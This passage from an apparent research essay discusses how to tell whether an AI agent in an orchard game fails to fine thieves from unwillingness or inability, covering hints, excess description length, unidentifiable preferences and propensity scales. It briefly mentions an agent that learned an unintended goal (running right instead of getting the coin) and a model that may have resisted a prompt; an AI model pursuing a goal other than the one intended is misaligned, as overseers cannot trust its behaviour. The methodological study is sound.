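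A quiz supports this. The agent reports a theft in 91 of 100 episodes but names the right player in only 25, usually answering that it doesn't know. So it detects most thefts but often fails to identify the thief. Even when a defector looks and moves like its old training partner, the agent fines it in only 9% of episodes, so the defector's unfamiliarity isn't the main problem.

The agent fails to retaliate because it can't tell who stole and because it reasonably holds back when fines are useless. Only the first problem needs fixing, by giving the agent a better view of who picks what. It is still unclear why the agent fines a known thief fairly often when fines are useless, though it may value punishment for its own sake or doubt the message. It is also unclear why it spares the thief in 16% of episodes where fining would benefit the agent. Automatic fines could show whether it tried to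 fine the thief and failed in some of those episodes.

### When a test hints or teaches

The harmless messages in the invented example control for the effect of mentioning a player. But an accusation also hints that somebody wants the thief punished, and the harmless messages don't control for that.

A ledger would give the same information with less of a hint. It lists what each player picked and from which tree in every round, whether or not anyone stole. Suppose the invented agent fines the thief in 27% of episodes with the ledger and 30% with the message. A large effect from the hint would then be unlikely. But with 100 episodes per condition, the margin of error on the difference is about 13 points, so an effect of 15 points would still be possible.

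Instructions are a stronger intervention than hints. Yadav and colleagues wrote that their explicit instructions change what a model believes "following instructions" entails. If a model starts fining defectors because the prompt tells it to, that shows it can, but not how often it would without the instruction.

Brief training has the opposite problem, because it may create the ability it was supposed to reveal. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a hidden ability and a missing one can look identical before training, and that accuracy can rise with more data in both cases. They propose measuring how much information the model absorbs:

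excess description length = (total surprise during training) − *n* × (average surprise of the finished model on new examples).

*n* is the number of training examples. The surprise at a correct answer, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability the model gave that answer. The experimenter measures the surprise before the model learns from that example.

For example, suppose two agents must learn to name the thief from four options, and both start by giving the right answer a probability of 1/4, which is 2 bits of surprise. The first agent has 2 bits of surprise on its first example, 1 on its second and none after that, so it absorbs 3 bits in total. The second has 2 bits on each of its first 40 examples and then drops to zero, so it absorbs 80. Both finish with perfect scores, but the first probably had most of the ability already.

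However, a low figure is not proof. Donoway and colleagues show that a single example can remove a lot of uncertainty about a rule, and "fine whoever took your apple" is short enough that one example might teach it. Early gains can also come from learning the answer format.

Reward-based training that keeps the model close to its original version is safer than demonstrations for revealing an ability the model already had. According to *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026), this kind of reward-based training may only amplify what the model could already do, while good enough demonstrations can teach it behaviour it would never have produced itself. The experimenter should also test the agent on a kind of theft that the training left out.

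### Goals that behaviour can't pin down

Even perfect results on every test would not be enough to establish what an agent wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent as a reward function *R*, which scores its actions, and a planner *p*, which turns that reward into a policy π, so that *p*(*R*) = π. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and mistakes.

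For any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. To prove this, take a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. An agent that never punishes could therefore have a reward function that gives high reward for revenge and a planner whose output doesn't depend on it.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, in any reasonable programming language, three absurd pairs are among the shortest descriptions of an agent:

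- It values nothing, and its planner just outputs its policy.
- It values doing exactly what it does, and takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- It values *not* doing what it does, and takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner also leaves the policy unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the description. A pacifist that plans well therefore behaves exactly like an agent that wants to punish but reliably does the opposite of what it wants.

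The theorem already assumes complete knowledge of the policy, including what the agent would do in every situation an experimenter could set up. More interventions reveal more of the policy, but they can't choose among the pairs that fit it. That takes assumptions about the agent, and the test plan relies on several:

- Naming the thief changes what the agent knows and leaves its goals alone.
- The agent serves its own goals better, on average, when it knows more.
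- Changing the payoffs doesn't change what the agent values, and the agent can work out which move now earns more.
- Steering towards retaliation changes the agent's goals and not its perception.

Under these assumptions, the invented agent presumably values what successful fines achieve, because it fined more when it knew the thief and when fines worked. The reversed pair fits the same data, but it implies that the agent defeats its own purposes more often whenever it learns something useful. That is a good reason to reject the reversed pair, but it comes from the second assumption, not the data.

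Some of the assumptions can be tested. In the example, the effects of the two changes multiplied, as expected if each change affected a different link, whereas automating requests for o3-mini evidently changed more than one link. An experimenter with an artificial agent can also inspect its network and training reward, while Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem considers only the policy. The training reward isn't conclusive either, since the CoinRun agent was rewarded for getting the coin but learned to run right.

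Even if we assume that the agent plans perfectly, its past behaviour may not tell us what it will do in a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an agent that always takes the best action according to its own model of the world, and whose model correctly predicts the effects of its actions in training. In one example, a medical AI has learned the effects of two treatments. Two world models fit everything it has done, but they imply opposite treatment choices for patients whose blood pressure a second drug holds fixed.

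How much an observer can rule out about an agent's behavior in a new situation depends partly on how often that situation came up in training. If partners almost never defected, Bellot and colleagues' condition can't rule out any response to a defection. The experimenter has to make partners defect and observe the agent's response, because no one could predict it from even a complete record of the agent's cooperative games.

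Asking an agent questions may reveal things that watching it can't. In a navigation task with a single agent, *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) found that observers could infer the agent's motivations almost perfectly from its actions, but identified its belief system correctly less than half the time. The paper suggests asking agents to explain their decisions, which the quizzes in the test plan are also meant to do.

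### Could a propensity scale measure readiness to retaliate?

The two-sided model of propensity by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues is another way to separate willingness from ability. They scale its curve so that the chance of success is 1 in the middle of an item's band of suitable propensities and close to one half at the edges.

On a scale for retaliation, −3 could mean never retaliating and +3 retaliating for the slightest offence. Suppose a supplier has missed three deliveries without explanation, and the agent's goal is to protect its budget. It can keep paying, stop paying, or spend the whole budget on a lawsuit. Stopping is correct, and the band might run from −1 to 2. With the slope set to 1, the model gives these chances of success:

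| Propensity θ | Chance of choosing to stop paying |
| --- | --- |
| −3 (never retaliates) | 2% |
| 0.5 (middle of the band) | 100% |
| 3 (retaliates for anything) | 14% |

After many items with different bands, the experimenter picks the θ that makes the agent's successes and failures most likely.

Such a scale would measure willingness fairly directly. Each item identifies who did what, so the agent doesn't have to detect or attribute anything. Each item also includes a goal, and holding back counts as correct when it serves that goal, so a forbearing agent would pass items that a pacifist would fail. The invented agent should score near the middle of the scale, although it fines only 8% of thieves in play.

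Nobody seems to have built a scale for retaliation yet. The battery of 28 propensities by Romero and colleagues has no scale for retaliation or reciprocity. Its closest is cooperativeness, which concerns teamwork and sharing resources. To add a scale, researchers would describe its seven levels, have a language model write items for ten settings, and have another model judge each item's band of levels without seeing the intended one. For the existing scales, the second model matched both ends of the band for 30.5% of items and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. Agreement between two models doesn't show that either is right. Withdrawal and sanctions would need separate scales, since people judge accidents differently when they can leave a partner than when they can punish one.

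Tests that use prompts can still leave it unclear whether a model is unwilling or unable. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to push models up and down four scales, and most models followed. But Llama 3.2 stayed on the cautious side of a scale for answering beyond one's knowledge, even when the prompt told it to overreach. The researchers say it may have been unable to follow the prompt or may have resisted it.

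A larger concern is that answers to written items may not predict behaviour in a game. Describing the offence in an item reveals that it happened, which carries all the risks of hinting. Both papers leave agents in long social interactions to future work. On benchmarks the predictor hadn't seen, adding propensities to capabilities improved the prediction of models' successes by only 0.019 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

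To check the scale directly, researchers could give it to many agents and then have them play in the orchard. If the scale works, the scores should predict how often each agent fines a named thief when fining brings a net benefit. They should predict fines less well in the original game, where an agent may be willing to punish but not know whom to punish.
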